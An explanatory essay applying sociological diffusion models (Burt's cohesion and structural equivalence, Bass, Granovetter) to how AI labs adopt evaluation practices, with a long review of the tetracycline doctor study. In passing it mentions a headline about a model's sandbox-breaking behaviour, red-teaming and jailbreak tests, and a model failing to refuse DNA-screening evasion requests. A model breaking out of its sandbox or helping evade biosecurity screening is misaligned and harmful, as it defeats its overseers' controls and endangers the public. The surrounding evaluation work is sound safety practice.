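# How evaluation practices spread between AI labs: direct contact or imitation of similar labs

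## What counts as an evaluation practice, and when has it spread?

AI labs, the companies that train large general-purpose AI models, test their models before release and publish some of the results. An evaluation practice is any repeatable way of running or reporting these tests, such as a benchmark, an exercise in which people try to get past a model's safeguards, or a rule about when testing has to take place. The labs' practices have come to look alike. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, compared the safety policies of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that three dangers came up most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and AI that automates AI research. Two competing explanations of diffusion, the spread of a practice through a population over time, could account for how so many companies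 arrived at such similar lists.

According to the contact explanation, a practice spreads between organisations that deal with each other, for example when engineers talk to friends at rival firms, people change employers, or two labs work with the same outside tester. Sociologists call this cohesion.

The rival explanation is that a lab imitates labs in the same position, with the same kinds of customers, investors and regulators, because it cannot risk looking worse than they do. This requires no direct contact between them. Sociologists call this similarity of position structural equivalence, and they have built formal models of both imitation and spread through direct contact.

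How to get a good test to every lab depends on whether practices spread through direct contact or imitation. If they spread through contact, labs without ties to the others will miss even good practices, and the remedy is to bring those labs into the group. If labs copy similar labs instead, they don't need introductions. What the leading labs publish then sets the standard, including its weaknesses, and if a leading lab quietly drops a test, its rivals may feel free to drop it too.

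Deciding whether practices spread through direct contact or imitation requires a record of which lab adopted which practice, and when. This record is hard to compile because "testing a model" covers several activities, and labs carry out many of them in private.

### What a lab tests

A system card is the document a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and their results. OpenAI published a recent one, the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, on 17 November 2026, the day it released its flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra. The card also covers a sibling model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

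The simplest kind of test is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. One of Anthropic's benchmarks measures what share of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities a model rediscovers. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Some of the benchmarks in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card are more unusual. For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics, according to the description quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis.

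A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm. OpenAI's card lists these evaluations under the headings of biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under each heading, the company separates evaluations that bear on a risk threshold from what it calls "additional informational assessments". OpenAI's policy, which METR excerpts, has two thresholds. A model is "High" if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the verdicts that Astra and Sol are both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, while only Astra is High in self-improvement.

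Red-teaming is less standardized. Researchers try to get past a model's safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Labs turn some of these attacks into standing tests. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has separate headings for static jailbreaks (a jailbreak is a prompt that defeats a safeguard) and jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. With GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that resistance to jailbreaks had declined and adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse.

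Another practice is external testing, in which a third-party evaluator, a private or governmental organisation outside the lab, tests the lab's models. The results can lead the lab to change a model. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The most consequential finding came from a benchmark on evading the screening that DNA-synthesis companies apply to orders. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

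Governments also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which the model has to obtain an encrypted version of the system administrator's password. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts with its cyber safeguards off, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian story. The result became public about two weeks after the model was released. Labs also keep assessing their models after release, and the safety policies that METR compared typically call for evaluation during training, before deployment and afterwards.

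### Four things that can spread

When people say that one lab has "adopted" another's testing, they may mean any of four things.

One kind of evaluation practice is an instrument, meaning a particular test set. An example is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about practical virology. When SecureBio ran it on GPT-6.2 Astra, the model scored about 61%, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, also lists VCT as an evaluation for CB-1, the lower of the company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk.

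Another is a procedure for running the test, which covers the wording of the prompts, the number of attempts, the treatment of refusals, and whether the safeguards are on. SecureBio's 61% excludes the questions that the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows rather than what a member of the public could get out of it. Sometimes a test's name includes part of the procedure, such as the question format in "ProtocolQA Open-Ended" and "Multi-select Virology Troubleshooting", both listed in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports Anthropic's warning that results can change with the choice between multiple-choice and open-ended questions, and even with the order of the answer options.

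A decision rule states which results trigger which actions. OpenAI's policy requires robust safeguards for a High model before deployment, and for a Critical model during development as well, whether or not the company plans to deploy it. A model counts as High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. That definition doesn't mention a VCT score, so two labs can run the same virology questions and use the results in different decision rules.

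Decision rules are also the hardest of the four to copy from the outside, because much of the rule may never be written down. Anthropic had teams of experts attempt biology tasks with Claude Mythos 5.2 and had graders score the resulting reports. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the company concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the higher of its thresholds. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agreed with the conclusion but complained that nobody outside could tell what number would have changed it. A rival could imitate the trial from the published description, but it would have to guess the cut-off or ask Anthropic.

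The last kind of practice is the reporting format, which is how a lab presents its testing. One example is the system card. Another is the safety framework, a published policy in which a lab states which capability levels it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them.

METR checked twelve safety frameworks for nine elements. It found four of the nine in the framework from Cohere, a developer of language models: security for the model's weights (the trained parameters, which someone could steal), safeguards on deployment, some form of oversight, and a process for updating the policy. METR listed no capability thresholds for Cohere, no conditions for halting development or deployment, and nothing on how often to test or how to draw out a model's full abilities. Cohere may well do some of this in practice, but in its written framework it had adopted the reporting format without the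 decision rule or testing procedure that accompany it elsewhere.

The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a different gap. It did contain thresholds, but METR found no commitments in it on when to test models or on drawing out their full capabilities. A table of adoptions that ticked "safety framework" for both companies would group two rather different adoptions together.

### What shows that a lab has adopted a practice

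Evidence of adoption comes mainly from published scores, public commitments and external testers' reports.

A published score is good evidence that somebody ran an evaluation on a model but poor evidence of how they ran it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered more than 100,000 reported results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported, the outside parties filled in 16.6% of those fields and the developers none. This matters for diffusion because two labs that report the same benchmark may have run different tests. Readers can rarely check, because only one party has reported anything for 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the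 same metric, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases.

Commitments have the opposite weakness, in that they are clearly dated but record only a promise to adopt a practice. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, governments and labs launched commitments under which companies promise to publish a safety framework. By December 2025, twenty companies had signed up and twelve had published one. Counting signatures would have overstated the number of adopters by two-thirds.

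An external tester's report is probably the best of the three, since it tends to describe the procedure and is written by someone outside the lab. But it shows the tester's practice, not necessarily the lab's. OpenAI gave SecureBio access and acted on the findings, but that is not the same as adopting SecureBio's benchmarks. The report may also cover a different model from the one on sale. Help Net Security names METR among the organisations that tested the model underlying Mythos 5.2 before release, and thezvi adds that METR had an early version that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released.

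All of this concerns testing that somebody chose to make public, and much testing stays inside the companies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically give outside assessors access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. A lab could run a rival's test for a year, or hire the rival's tester, without any public record of it.

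Even when an evaluation leaves a public trace, the trace appears late. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, and SecureBio published its account on 2 December. That was 37 days after it first got access, even though everyone involved meant to publish. The delay has no upper limit when a lab runs a test in-house and mentions it only when it chooses to.

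Release schedules distort the dates further, because labs report most of their testing when they have a model to sell. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra followed on 3 September. If a new test had first appeared in both cards, readers could not tell from the two-day gap which company had used it first or whether either had learned of it from the other, because the gap would reflect only when each company finished its product.

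A publication date shows only that a lab had adopted a practice by then, and it may have done so long before. This uncertainty affects the two explanations differently, because a lab can copy a rival's published document only after it comes out, whereas a lab that hears about a test from a friend can start the same week. If a lab demonstrably used a practice before any public description of it existed, it cannot have imitated published work, and contact becomes a serious possibility alongside independent invention. But reporting a practice after a rival does not prove imitation. A lab that reports a test six months after its rival may have read the rival's system card, or it may have been running the test privately all along.

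## How do the two explanations work, and when do they predict different adopters?

Adoption dates are of little use without the date each explanation predicts for each lab. *Social Contagion and Innovation* (Burt, 1987), a sociological study of doctors deciding whether to prescribe a new antibiotic, showed how to calculate both dates. The theory is about individuals, so applying it to AI labs takes some care, because a company has many employees who talk to outsiders, and they don't all want the same thing.

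### Discussion and rivalry

Both explanations assume that potential adopters, such as a doctor hearing of a new drug or a lab considering a new test, don't know whether the benefits justify the trouble. Burt assumes that information is plentiful but trustworthy information is scarce, so people look at what others have done to decide how to respond reasonably. The two explanations differ in which others they expect people to look at.

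According to the cohesion explanation, people deciding whether to adopt a new practice are influenced by those they talk to. Two colleagues discuss the practice and come to share a view of its benefits and drawbacks, so once one adopts it, the other soon does too. The effect is stronger when their communication is more frequent and empathic. Suppose the biosecurity teams of two labs meet regularly and argue about whether a set of virology questions is useful for assessing real danger. If they come to agree that it is, both labs will probably start using it at about the same time.

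Structural equivalence spreads practices through rivalry. Two people are structurally equivalent to the extent that they have the same relations with everyone else in the population, so that either could replace the other. Burt's examples include two siblings close in age whose parents want good grades from both, and two graduate students who trained under the same professors and publish the same kind of work. When one adopts something that makes him more attractive to the people they both depend on, the other has a reason to adopt it quickly.

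To keep customers and investors, a lab may run a test that a rival reports, even if its own researchers think the test is worthless.

The two explanations also predict different timing. Under structural equivalence, adoption by people in other positions has little effect, however often one talks to them. Burt allows that it might make someone nervous, since it is a sign that they will soon have to decide for themselves. But they can safely ignore the innovation until it reaches their own position, and then they have to move fast to avoid the embarrassment of being last. Adoptions should therefore cluster in time among rivals. Under cohesion, adoptions should follow lines of communication, even between very different organisations, for example from a large lab to a start-up whose founders still have friends there.

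### Three situations

Suppose there are two labs, A and B, and two other organisations, P and Q, which could be customers, investors or other labs. A has just adopted a new test, and we want to predict whether B will follow.

If A and B talk to each other and both have close ties to P and Q, they are both linked and equivalent. Both explanations then predict that B will follow A, so if B does, that doesn't help us decide between them.

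If labs A and B talk to each other, but A's only other close tie is to P and B's is to Q, they are not structurally equivalent. When A adopts an evaluation practice, cohesion predicts that B will adopt it too. Structural equivalence does not, because A couldn't take B's place with Q, so B loses nothing by not adopting it.

If labs A and B never talk but both have close ties to P and Q, they are structurally equivalent. Structural equivalence, unlike cohesion, then predicts that B will follow A in adopting a practice.

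Only pairs of labs that are linked or equivalent, but not both, can distinguish the two explanations, which rules out a good deal of evidence that looks relevant. Burt points out that a population of closed cliques can't be used for this, because people in a clique both talk to one another and have the same relations with everybody else. He suspected that when earlier researchers found friends adopting things together, the friends were often also rivals.

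The same problem arises with AI labs. If the leading labs all talk to one another and all compete for the same customers, even precise adoption dates can't show whether a practice spread through contact or imitation. The informative cases would be a lab that competes with the leaders but has no contact with them, or one that is in contact with them but has a quite different business.

### The model

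Burt's model predicts the date on which a particular lab, j, adopts a practice:

x_j = b_p p_j + b_s Σ_i w_ji x_i + e_j

Here x_j is lab j's adoption date, in months since the practice became available. The term p_j represents whatever inclines the lab to adopt early or late regardless of what others do, such as its budget or its founders' views, and b_p is the strength of p_j's effect on the adoption date.

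The middle term represents social influence. For every other lab i, x_i is its adoption date and w_ji is its share of the influence on lab j. The shares lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so the sum Σ_i w_ji x_i is a weighted average of the other labs' adoption dates, which Burt calls the adoption norm. The coefficient b_s measures how closely labs follow this norm. At zero there is no social influence, and at 0.5 a lab adopts half a month later for every month that the norm is later. The last term, e_j, is what the model leaves unexplained.

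The influence shares come from a second formula:

w_ji = proximity(j,i)^v / Σ_k proximity(j,k)^v

Proximity(j,i) measures how close lab i is to lab j. The denominator sums over every lab k other than j, so the shares add up to 1. The exponent v sets how quickly influence falls with distance. When v is high, a lab attends only to its closest contacts or nearest rivals. When v is well below 1, almost any lab it communicates with or shares contacts with has some influence on it.

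Burt borrowed the exponent v from psychophysics, where experiments had found that perceived magnitude often follows a power of the physical magnitude. Here the perceived magnitude is closeness. Burt adds that people may use different frames of reference for different innovations, so v can differ between practices. A lab might look only at its nearest rival when deciding whether to publish a safety framework, but at the whole industry when choosing a coding benchmark.

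The two explanations use the same equations and differ only in how they measure proximity. Cohesion measures it by how often and how empathetically two labs communicate, and structural equivalence by how similar their relations with third parties are.

### A worked example

Suppose Lab E has two contacts and is closer to Lab F, with a proximity of 4, than to Lab G, with a proximity of 1. Lab F adopted a test in month 2 and Lab G in month 7. With v = 1, F has four-fifths of the influence and G one-fifth, so the adoption norm under cohesion is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3. If Lab E follows its contacts, it should adopt in month 3.

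Two other labs, R and S, hold positions similar to Lab E's. R has a proximity of 4 and adopted in month 10, while S has a proximity of 1 and adopted in month 5. Weighting each month by the lab's share of the total proximity gives a norm under structural equivalence of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, so Lab E should adopt in month 9 if it follows its rivals.

When v = 2, the formula squares the proximities to 16 and 1, so the closer lab's share of influence rises from 80% to 16/17, or about 94%. The cohesion norm falls to (16 × 2 + 1 × 7) / 17, or about month 2.3, and the equivalence norm rises to (16 × 10 + 1 × 5) / 17, or about month 9.7. As v grows, each norm moves closer to the date of the closest lab.

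| Exponent v | Influence of the closer lab | Month predicted by cohesion | Month predicted by equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 3.7 | 8.3 |
| 1 | 80% | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| 2 | 94% | 2.3 | 9.7 |
| Very large | Nearly 100% | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The gap between the predictions widens in this table only because Lab E's closest contact adopted early and its closest rival adopted late. If we swap the dates within each pair, F adopts in month 7, G in month 2, R in month 5 and S in month 10. With v = 1, both explanations then predict month 6, even though Lab E's contacts and rivals are entirely different companies. Burt makes the general point that the predictions can differ where ties cut across positions, but do not necessarily do so.

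The full equation predicts Lab E's adoption date from its own inclinations as well as these norms. If its inclinations contribute 4 months and b_s is 0.5, the original dates with v = 1 give month 5.5 under cohesion and month 8.5 under equivalence. The six-month gap between the norms becomes a three-month gap between the predicted dates, which is hard to detect for AI labs. For example, a lab that adopts a test in month 5 but doesn't publish its next system card until month 9 would look like an imitator of its rivals.

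A more basic problem is that the model ignores the order in which labs adopted. It averages the dates of all the labs that count toward a lab's norm, including those that adopted later. Under equivalence, the norm for Lab E is month 9, but Lab R, which supplies most of that norm, didn't adopt until month 10. Lab R's adoption can't have prompted Lab E's, which came a month earlier. A good fit therefore shows that labs in the same position adopted at around the same time. To say that one lab's adoption triggered another's, a researcher also has to check which came first.

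Ordinary regression has a related problem. Each lab's date helps determine the norms of the labs around it, which in turn help determine its own date, so the usual estimate of b_s is unreliable even in a large sample. Burt acknowledged this and warned readers not to apply routine significance tests to his coefficients. He also had no proper way to estimate v. He tried whole-number values and kept those where the effect was strong or had levelled off, a method he called "exceedingly crude". Anyone who picks v this way for a dozen labs could find a decent fit by luck.

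### Measuring contact and position

The doctors in Burt's data named the colleagues they asked for advice or discussed cases with. In the best-fitting version of the cohesion model, if a doctor named four colleagues, each had a quarter of the influence on that doctor.

Contact between companies is harder to define because it takes several forms. In *Emergence of Communication Networks*, Monge and Contractor review a classification that separates routine data exchanges between organisations, meetings between their official representatives, and private exchanges between their employees. Two labs could sit on the same industry committee without their engineers ever speaking, and employees of labs with no official dealings could be friends.

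How much contact matters depends on what is spreading. Monge and Contractor also describe a distinction between migratory knowledge, which moves easily in books, designs and computer programs, and embedded knowledge, which is hard to move because it lies in relationships and ways of working. A published set of test questions is migratory, while the skill of getting a model to show everything it can do is at least partly embedded. Imitation at a distance should therefore work better for instruments and reporting formats than for procedures, and a lab that copies a rival's test from a document may end up with a weaker version of it.

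Measuring position requires a comparison of two labs' entire patterns of relations. Burt defines the distance between i and j as

d_ij = √[(z_ij − z_ji)² + Σ_k (z_ik − z_jk)² + Σ_k (z_ki − z_kj)²]

where z_ij is the strength of the relation from i to j, on a scale from 0 to 1, and k runs over everyone else. The first sum compares the relations that i and j have towards others, and the other sum compares the relations that others have towards them. To turn distance into proximity, Burt subtracts d_ij from the largest distance between j and anyone else in the population.

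In an example with two labs, A and B, all ties are mutual, and each counts as 1 if it exists and 0 if it doesn't. If A and B both have ties to P and Q, every difference is zero, and so is the distance. If A has a tie only to P, and B only to Q, each sum is 2 and the distance is √4 = 2. Whether A and B talk to each other doesn't change either result, because their own relation enters only through (z_ij − z_ji)², which is zero whenever the relation is equally strong in both directions.

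The formula does not include a lab's size, age or line of business. Monge and Contractor call these attributes and contrast them with relations, which network analysis studies. Two labs with a thousand employees each and similar chatbots are not structurally equivalent if one sells to American government agencies and the other to Chinese consumers. A small lab and a large one can be close to equivalent if they have the same investors, cloud supplier and customers.

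Resemblance is much easier to observe than equivalence, and the two often occur together because similar companies tend to find similar customers. A researcher who uses resemblance as a substitute for equivalence should say so. Similar labs may adopt the same test at the same time because it suits their products, without any rivalry, and that effect belongs in the p_j term of Burt's equation.

Burt also warns against treating equivalence as indirect contact. If Labs A and B both talk to P and Q, they hear the same advice, and that alone might explain why they act alike. Equivalence would then be only a roundabout form of cohesion, since in both cases a lab ends up reflecting the views of the people it talks to. Burt rejected this idea partly because he had found almost no sign that doctors followed the colleagues they spoke to directly, and he thought it odd to credit the same kind of influence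 when it was indirect. This argument depends on his finding about direct contact.

The theory allows for some indirect talk. Burt expects rivals to hear about each other through mutual acquaintances, which is one way they stay aware of each other without speaking. For example, a lab could learn from a shared customer that its rival has a new test, and then adopt the test because it fears losing that customer to the rival.

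The two explanations are hard to separate when an outside evaluator works for two rival AI labs. Testing both labs makes their patterns of relations more alike, and the evaluator may also pass a method from one to the other. If both labs then report the same test, a network model could lead researchers to attribute the match to rivalry when the evaluator's staff had passed the test on in a meeting. Contact through the evaluator is the better explanation if its dates show that it had the test before either lab did, and if labs in the same position that never hired it didn't adopt the test.

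### The shape of the adoption curve

Since data on ties is so hard to get, it would be convenient to tell the explanations apart from the overall pace of adoption. Marketing researchers have a standard model for this, which Frank Bass published in 1969:

dy/dt = (p + qy)(1 − y)

In this equation, y is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, and dy/dt is the rate at which that share grows. The coefficient p measures the tendency to adopt regardless of what others do (it is unrelated to p_j in Burt's equation), and q measures the tendency to adopt as others do. (1 − y) is the share who have yet to adopt.

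If q is zero, growth is fastest on the first day, when no organisation has adopted yet, and slows from then on. If p is zero and a few organisations have already adopted, growth follows qy(1 − y). It starts slowly because there are few adopters to follow, and it peaks when half have adopted and y(1 − y) equals a quarter (Burt's article mistakenly gives one-half). Total adoption over time then forms an S-shaped curve. If p and q are both above zero, the curve is S-shaped only if q is larger than p. For example, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.4 per month, adoption begins at 2% a month and peaks at about 11% a month when a little under half have adopted.

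An S-shape may therefore be a sign of social influence, but it can't show which kind. The equation multiplies q by the share of the whole population that has adopted, and contains no information on who talks to whom or who competes with whom. Burt plotted the adoption dates that cohesion predicted for his doctors and those that structural equivalence predicted, and both sets formed an S.

An S-shaped adoption curve is weak evidence even of social influence. If a law sets a deadline and most labs comply around that date, with a few early and a few late, total adoption will follow the same shape, even though no lab looked at what the others did. Burt notes that a steep curve can result from strong influence or from a practice that everyone wanted anyway. He regards the slow start as the most distinctive sign of contagion.

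A slow start is hard to see in a small industry, because much of the slow phase is over once a single lab adopts. In one of Burt's illustrations, where doctors have weak preferences for the drug and adoption depends wholly on earlier adopters, one initial adopter among 125 doctors leads to 16% adoption by the end of the study period, while ten lead to 70%. METR compared the safety policies of twelve companies. In an industry of twelve labs, one adopter is 8% of the population, the same share as ten of the 125 doctors.

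### Thresholds

Bass's equation treats everyone as equally easy to influence. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) instead assumes that people have different thresholds. A person's threshold is the share of the group that has to act before that person will, because only then do the benefits to them begin to exceed the drawbacks. Granovetter's main example is a riot, but he also applies the idea to the spread of innovations, such as contraception in a village where women wait to use it until enough of their neighbours do.

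If 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the next person, and so on until all 100 are rioting. But if the person with threshold 1 were slightly more cautious and had a threshold of 2, nobody would join the first rioter.

Let r(t) be the share of a group that has acted by time t, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are no higher than x. Everyone whose threshold has been met at time t acts by the next period, so r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]. The process stops when r(t) no longer changes.

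How much thresholds vary can matter more than their average. Granovetter considers 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25. As he increases the standard deviation, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit him with shifting attention from the average level of interest in collective action to its distribution.

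The number of labs that run a test is therefore a poor guide to how much labs want it. Even if every lab runs it, most may have had little interest in it and adopted it only because so many others had. If only one lab runs it, several others may be waiting for a second lab to adopt it before they do.

A threshold model can represent either contact or rivalry if some people count for more than others. In one of Granovetter's examples, friends have twice the influence of strangers. Suppose a lab will adopt a test once half of the ten other labs have done so. If four have adopted it, the lab waits, with each lab counted equally.

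If the lab counts its contacts double, and three of its four contacts have adopted, it counts seven adopters (three contacts at double weight plus one other lab) and seven non-adopters (one contact at double weight plus five others). Adopters make up 50%, so it adopts. If it counts its rivals double instead, and only one of its four rivals has adopted, it counts five adopters and nine non-adopters. Adopters then make up about 36%, so it waits.

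Whom labs watch can also affect how many eventually adopt. When Granovetter's colleagues added friendships to a simulation of the crowd with evenly spaced thresholds, the most common outcome under most settings fell from 100 rioters to one. In the crowd that had stopped at one rioter without friendships, adding them rarely raised the total above five or ten. Burt's model gives no comparable result, because it takes the other adoption dates as given and estimates when one more doctor, or lab, would have adopted.

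### Pressure from outside the pair

The explanations so far concern influence from one adopter to another. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, DiMaggio and Powell (1983) ask more broadly why organisations in the same field become so alike, a process they call isomorphism. They define a field to include both organisations that deal with one another and those that are structurally equivalent. They describe coercive, mimetic and normative pressures, which don't correspond neatly to Burt's two mechanisms.

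Mimetic pressure comes closest to structural equivalence. Organisations that are unsure of their goals or don't understand a technology well copy others that seem to be coping better. This fits AI testing, where there is no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. But uncertainty doesn't determine which lab gets copied. A lab could imitate a rival it has never spoken to or the lab where its head of safety used to work.

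Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as a government or a powerful customer. If a regulator orders every lab to run a test, the labs will adopt it together without influencing one another. A demand that applies to only some labs is harder to analyse. Suppose a cloud company requires the labs using its data centres to test their models for cyber risks. Those labs will adopt the tests at the same time, and sharing a supplier makes them more structurally equivalent. Under Burt's model this would look like rivalry, though a researcher could find the cloud company's requirement in the contract.

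Pressure to adopt a practice can also come from widely held beliefs about what a proper organisation looks like. Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism diffusion and decoupling*, recounts the older idea that organisations conform to these "rationalized myths". A lab might publish a safety framework because serious labs have one, with no particular company in mind. In Burt's terms, every other lab would then have the same influence on it. The cohesion norm and the equivalence norm would be the same average, so even precise adoption dates could not distinguish them.

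Normative pressure comes from the professions, through shared training and professional networks. It is partly a form of cohesion, because people in the same occupation meet, compare methods and change employers. But two evaluators who learned a technique from the same teacher may introduce it at rival labs years later without having spoken since. The labs' tests would then match because of the shared training, not recent contact. A revision to the technique can help distinguish the two cases. Evaluators who are still in touch should adopt the revision at about the same time, while those who share only their training may keep using the version they were taught.

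## What did the founding study of doctors find, and does the finding hold?

Burt tested his two models on data from *Medical Innovation* (1966), in which the sociologists Coleman, Katz and Menzel traced how doctors in four Illinois cities adopted tetracycline, an antibiotic that the drug company Lederle launched in November 1953. The book became the standard evidence that innovations spread through personal contact. Burt used the same data to argue that they spread through rivalry instead, and later researchers doubted whether the data supported either explanation.

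### The data

The cities were Peoria, Bloomington, Quincy and Galesburg. Researchers checked prescriptions at local pharmacies three days a month for 16 months, and dated each doctor's adoption to the month of the first tetracycline prescription they found. This gave usable records for 125 doctors. Sixteen of them had prescribed other drugs but not tetracycline, so the researchers put them in a final category after month 17.

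Pharmacy records are more reliable than doctors' memories, but the study checked only three days of them a month, so some doctors appear to have adopted the drug later than they did. The error runs only in that direction, because a doctor can't have started after the first recorded prescription. Similarly, the publication dates of AI labs' tests can be later than the labs' first use of them, but not earlier.

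Interviewers also asked the doctors where they usually turned for advice on treatment, and which three or four colleagues they most often discussed cases with. About half the names belonged to doctors outside the sample. The researchers interviewed 98 more doctors to fill in the network, but had no adoption dates for them.

Coleman and his colleagues found that doctors who advised each other or discussed cases tended to start prescribing tetracycline at about the same time. They concluded that professional discussion had spread the drug, especially in the first months and among doctors who often had such discussions.

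Burt traced the early effect to a flaw in the comparison. The original study compared each doctor's adoption date with those of contacts who had already adopted, and left out contacts who adopted later or never. A doctor who adopted in month 3 could only be compared with contacts who had adopted by month 3, so the dates were bound to be close. When Burt made the same omission, early adopters' dates had a correlation of 0.56 with their contacts' dates, but this fell to 0.03 when he included everyone. For structurally equivalent doctors it fell from 0.72 to 0.06, so the flaw would have made either explanation look stronger. The same mistake is easy to make with AI labs, because anyone looking for the origin of a lab's test naturally starts with the labs that had it first.

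### Burt's case for rivalry

Over the whole period, Burt regressed each doctor's adoption month on the month that each explanation predicted. The standardised coefficient was 0.32 for structural equivalence (t = 3.8) and 0.07 for cohesion (t = 0.7). When structural equivalence predicted a date one standard deviation later, the doctor's own date was on average about a third of a standard deviation later. Doctors whose structural equivalents all adopted immediately started about three and a half months after the launch, and each month that their equivalents delayed added a little over half a month to their own delay.

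The t-value compares a coefficient with its standard error, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as unlikely to be chance. Burt's warning against routine significance tests applies to these t-values. Missing data was a further problem, because about 40% of the average doctor's norm under structural equivalence, and 37% under cohesion, depended on doctors whose adoption dates were unknown. Burt gave each of these doctors the adoption date of whichever doctor had the strongest influence on them in the model. He reported that the amount of substituted data was not correlated with the adoption dates, but the norms were still partly guesses based on the models being tested.

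He also chose v, the exponent for distance, separately for each city. The values for structural equivalence ran from 2 in Galesburg to 12 in Bloomington. Choosing v separately in four cities made it easier for the rivalry model to fit the data. He used the best-fitting version of the cohesion model too, but it still fit poorly.

Burt also made a cruder comparison that doesn't depend on exact months. He checked whether each doctor was among the first half of doctors in their city to adopt, and whether the people they might be following were among the first third. Doctors conformed to their structural equivalents in 76 of 124 cases, and to their contacts in 56 of 117, slightly less than half. But he chose these cut-offs after seeing how the dates lined up, so the counts illustrate his result more than they confirm it.

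Doctors' own characteristics mattered at least as much as the people around them. Younger doctors began prescribing the drug about three and a half months before older ones, and those who remembered a visit from a drug salesman began two and a half months before those who didn't. Doctors who subscribed to many journals, or who thought keeping up with science was especially important, also started early. Holding such differences constant lowered the coefficient for structural equivalence from 0.32 to 0.24 and the one for cohesion from 0.07 to 0.05.

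The overall adoption curve also showed little sign of social influence. Burt fitted Bass's equation to it and estimated p = 0.081 and q = 0.207. With those values, adoption starts at about 8% of eventual adopters a month and peaks at only about 10%, so there is hardly any slow start. For the S-shaped curve that structural equivalence predicted, p was 0.018 and q was 0.414. Burt concluded that contagion was not the main reason doctors adopted tetracycline. He thought that where contagion did occur, it worked through rivalry.

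He was cautious about generalising this. The doctors were highly trained and had more information about new drugs than they could use, and he speculated that contact might matter less for people like that. Researchers at AI labs are also highly trained and have more information than they can use.

### The advertising campaign

If doctors were largely following their own inclinations, tetracycline must have appealed to many of them very quickly. Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001) argued in *Medical Innovation Revisited* that marketing was the reason. In the first year, Lederle's budget covered 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States, about two a week. The company also placed 26 advertisements in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and monthly ones in many other journals, and its salesmen visited doctors.

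Tetracycline was also easy for doctors to accept. It resembled antibiotics they already used, cost the same and had fewer side effects, and they could soon see whether it had worked. Van den Bulte and Lilien reasoned that doctors facing so little uncertainty did not much need their colleagues' opinions.

The doctors' own accounts only partly support this. In the original interviews, 57% named salesmen as the first influence on their decision and 7% named colleagues. But when doctors listed their sources of information in order, 28% named colleagues as the last source before adopting, more than named any other, and only 5% named salesmen. Doctors may have first heard about the drug from salesmen and then relied on colleagues to settle their remaining doubts.

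*Medical Innovation* paid little attention to marketing, even though it began as a study for Pfizer, another drug company, which wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. The questionnaire asked about that journal and about company newsletters, but not about ordinary journal advertising.

Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore counted the advertising pages in three other magazines that doctors read widely. They couldn't use the *Journal of the American Medical Association* because librarians had removed the advertising supplements before binding the issues. Since an advertisement may still have an effect after the month in which it appears, they calculated a running stock:

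M_t = m_t + (1 − d)M_(t−1)

Here m_t is the number of pages in month t, in hundreds, and d is the share of the old stock that wears off each month. A d of 0.25 fitted best. They calculated one stock for Lederle and another for its competitors.

They then used a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a doctor who hasn't yet adopted will do so this month:

P(i adopts in month t) = F(a·x_it + b Σ_j w_ij y_j,t−1)

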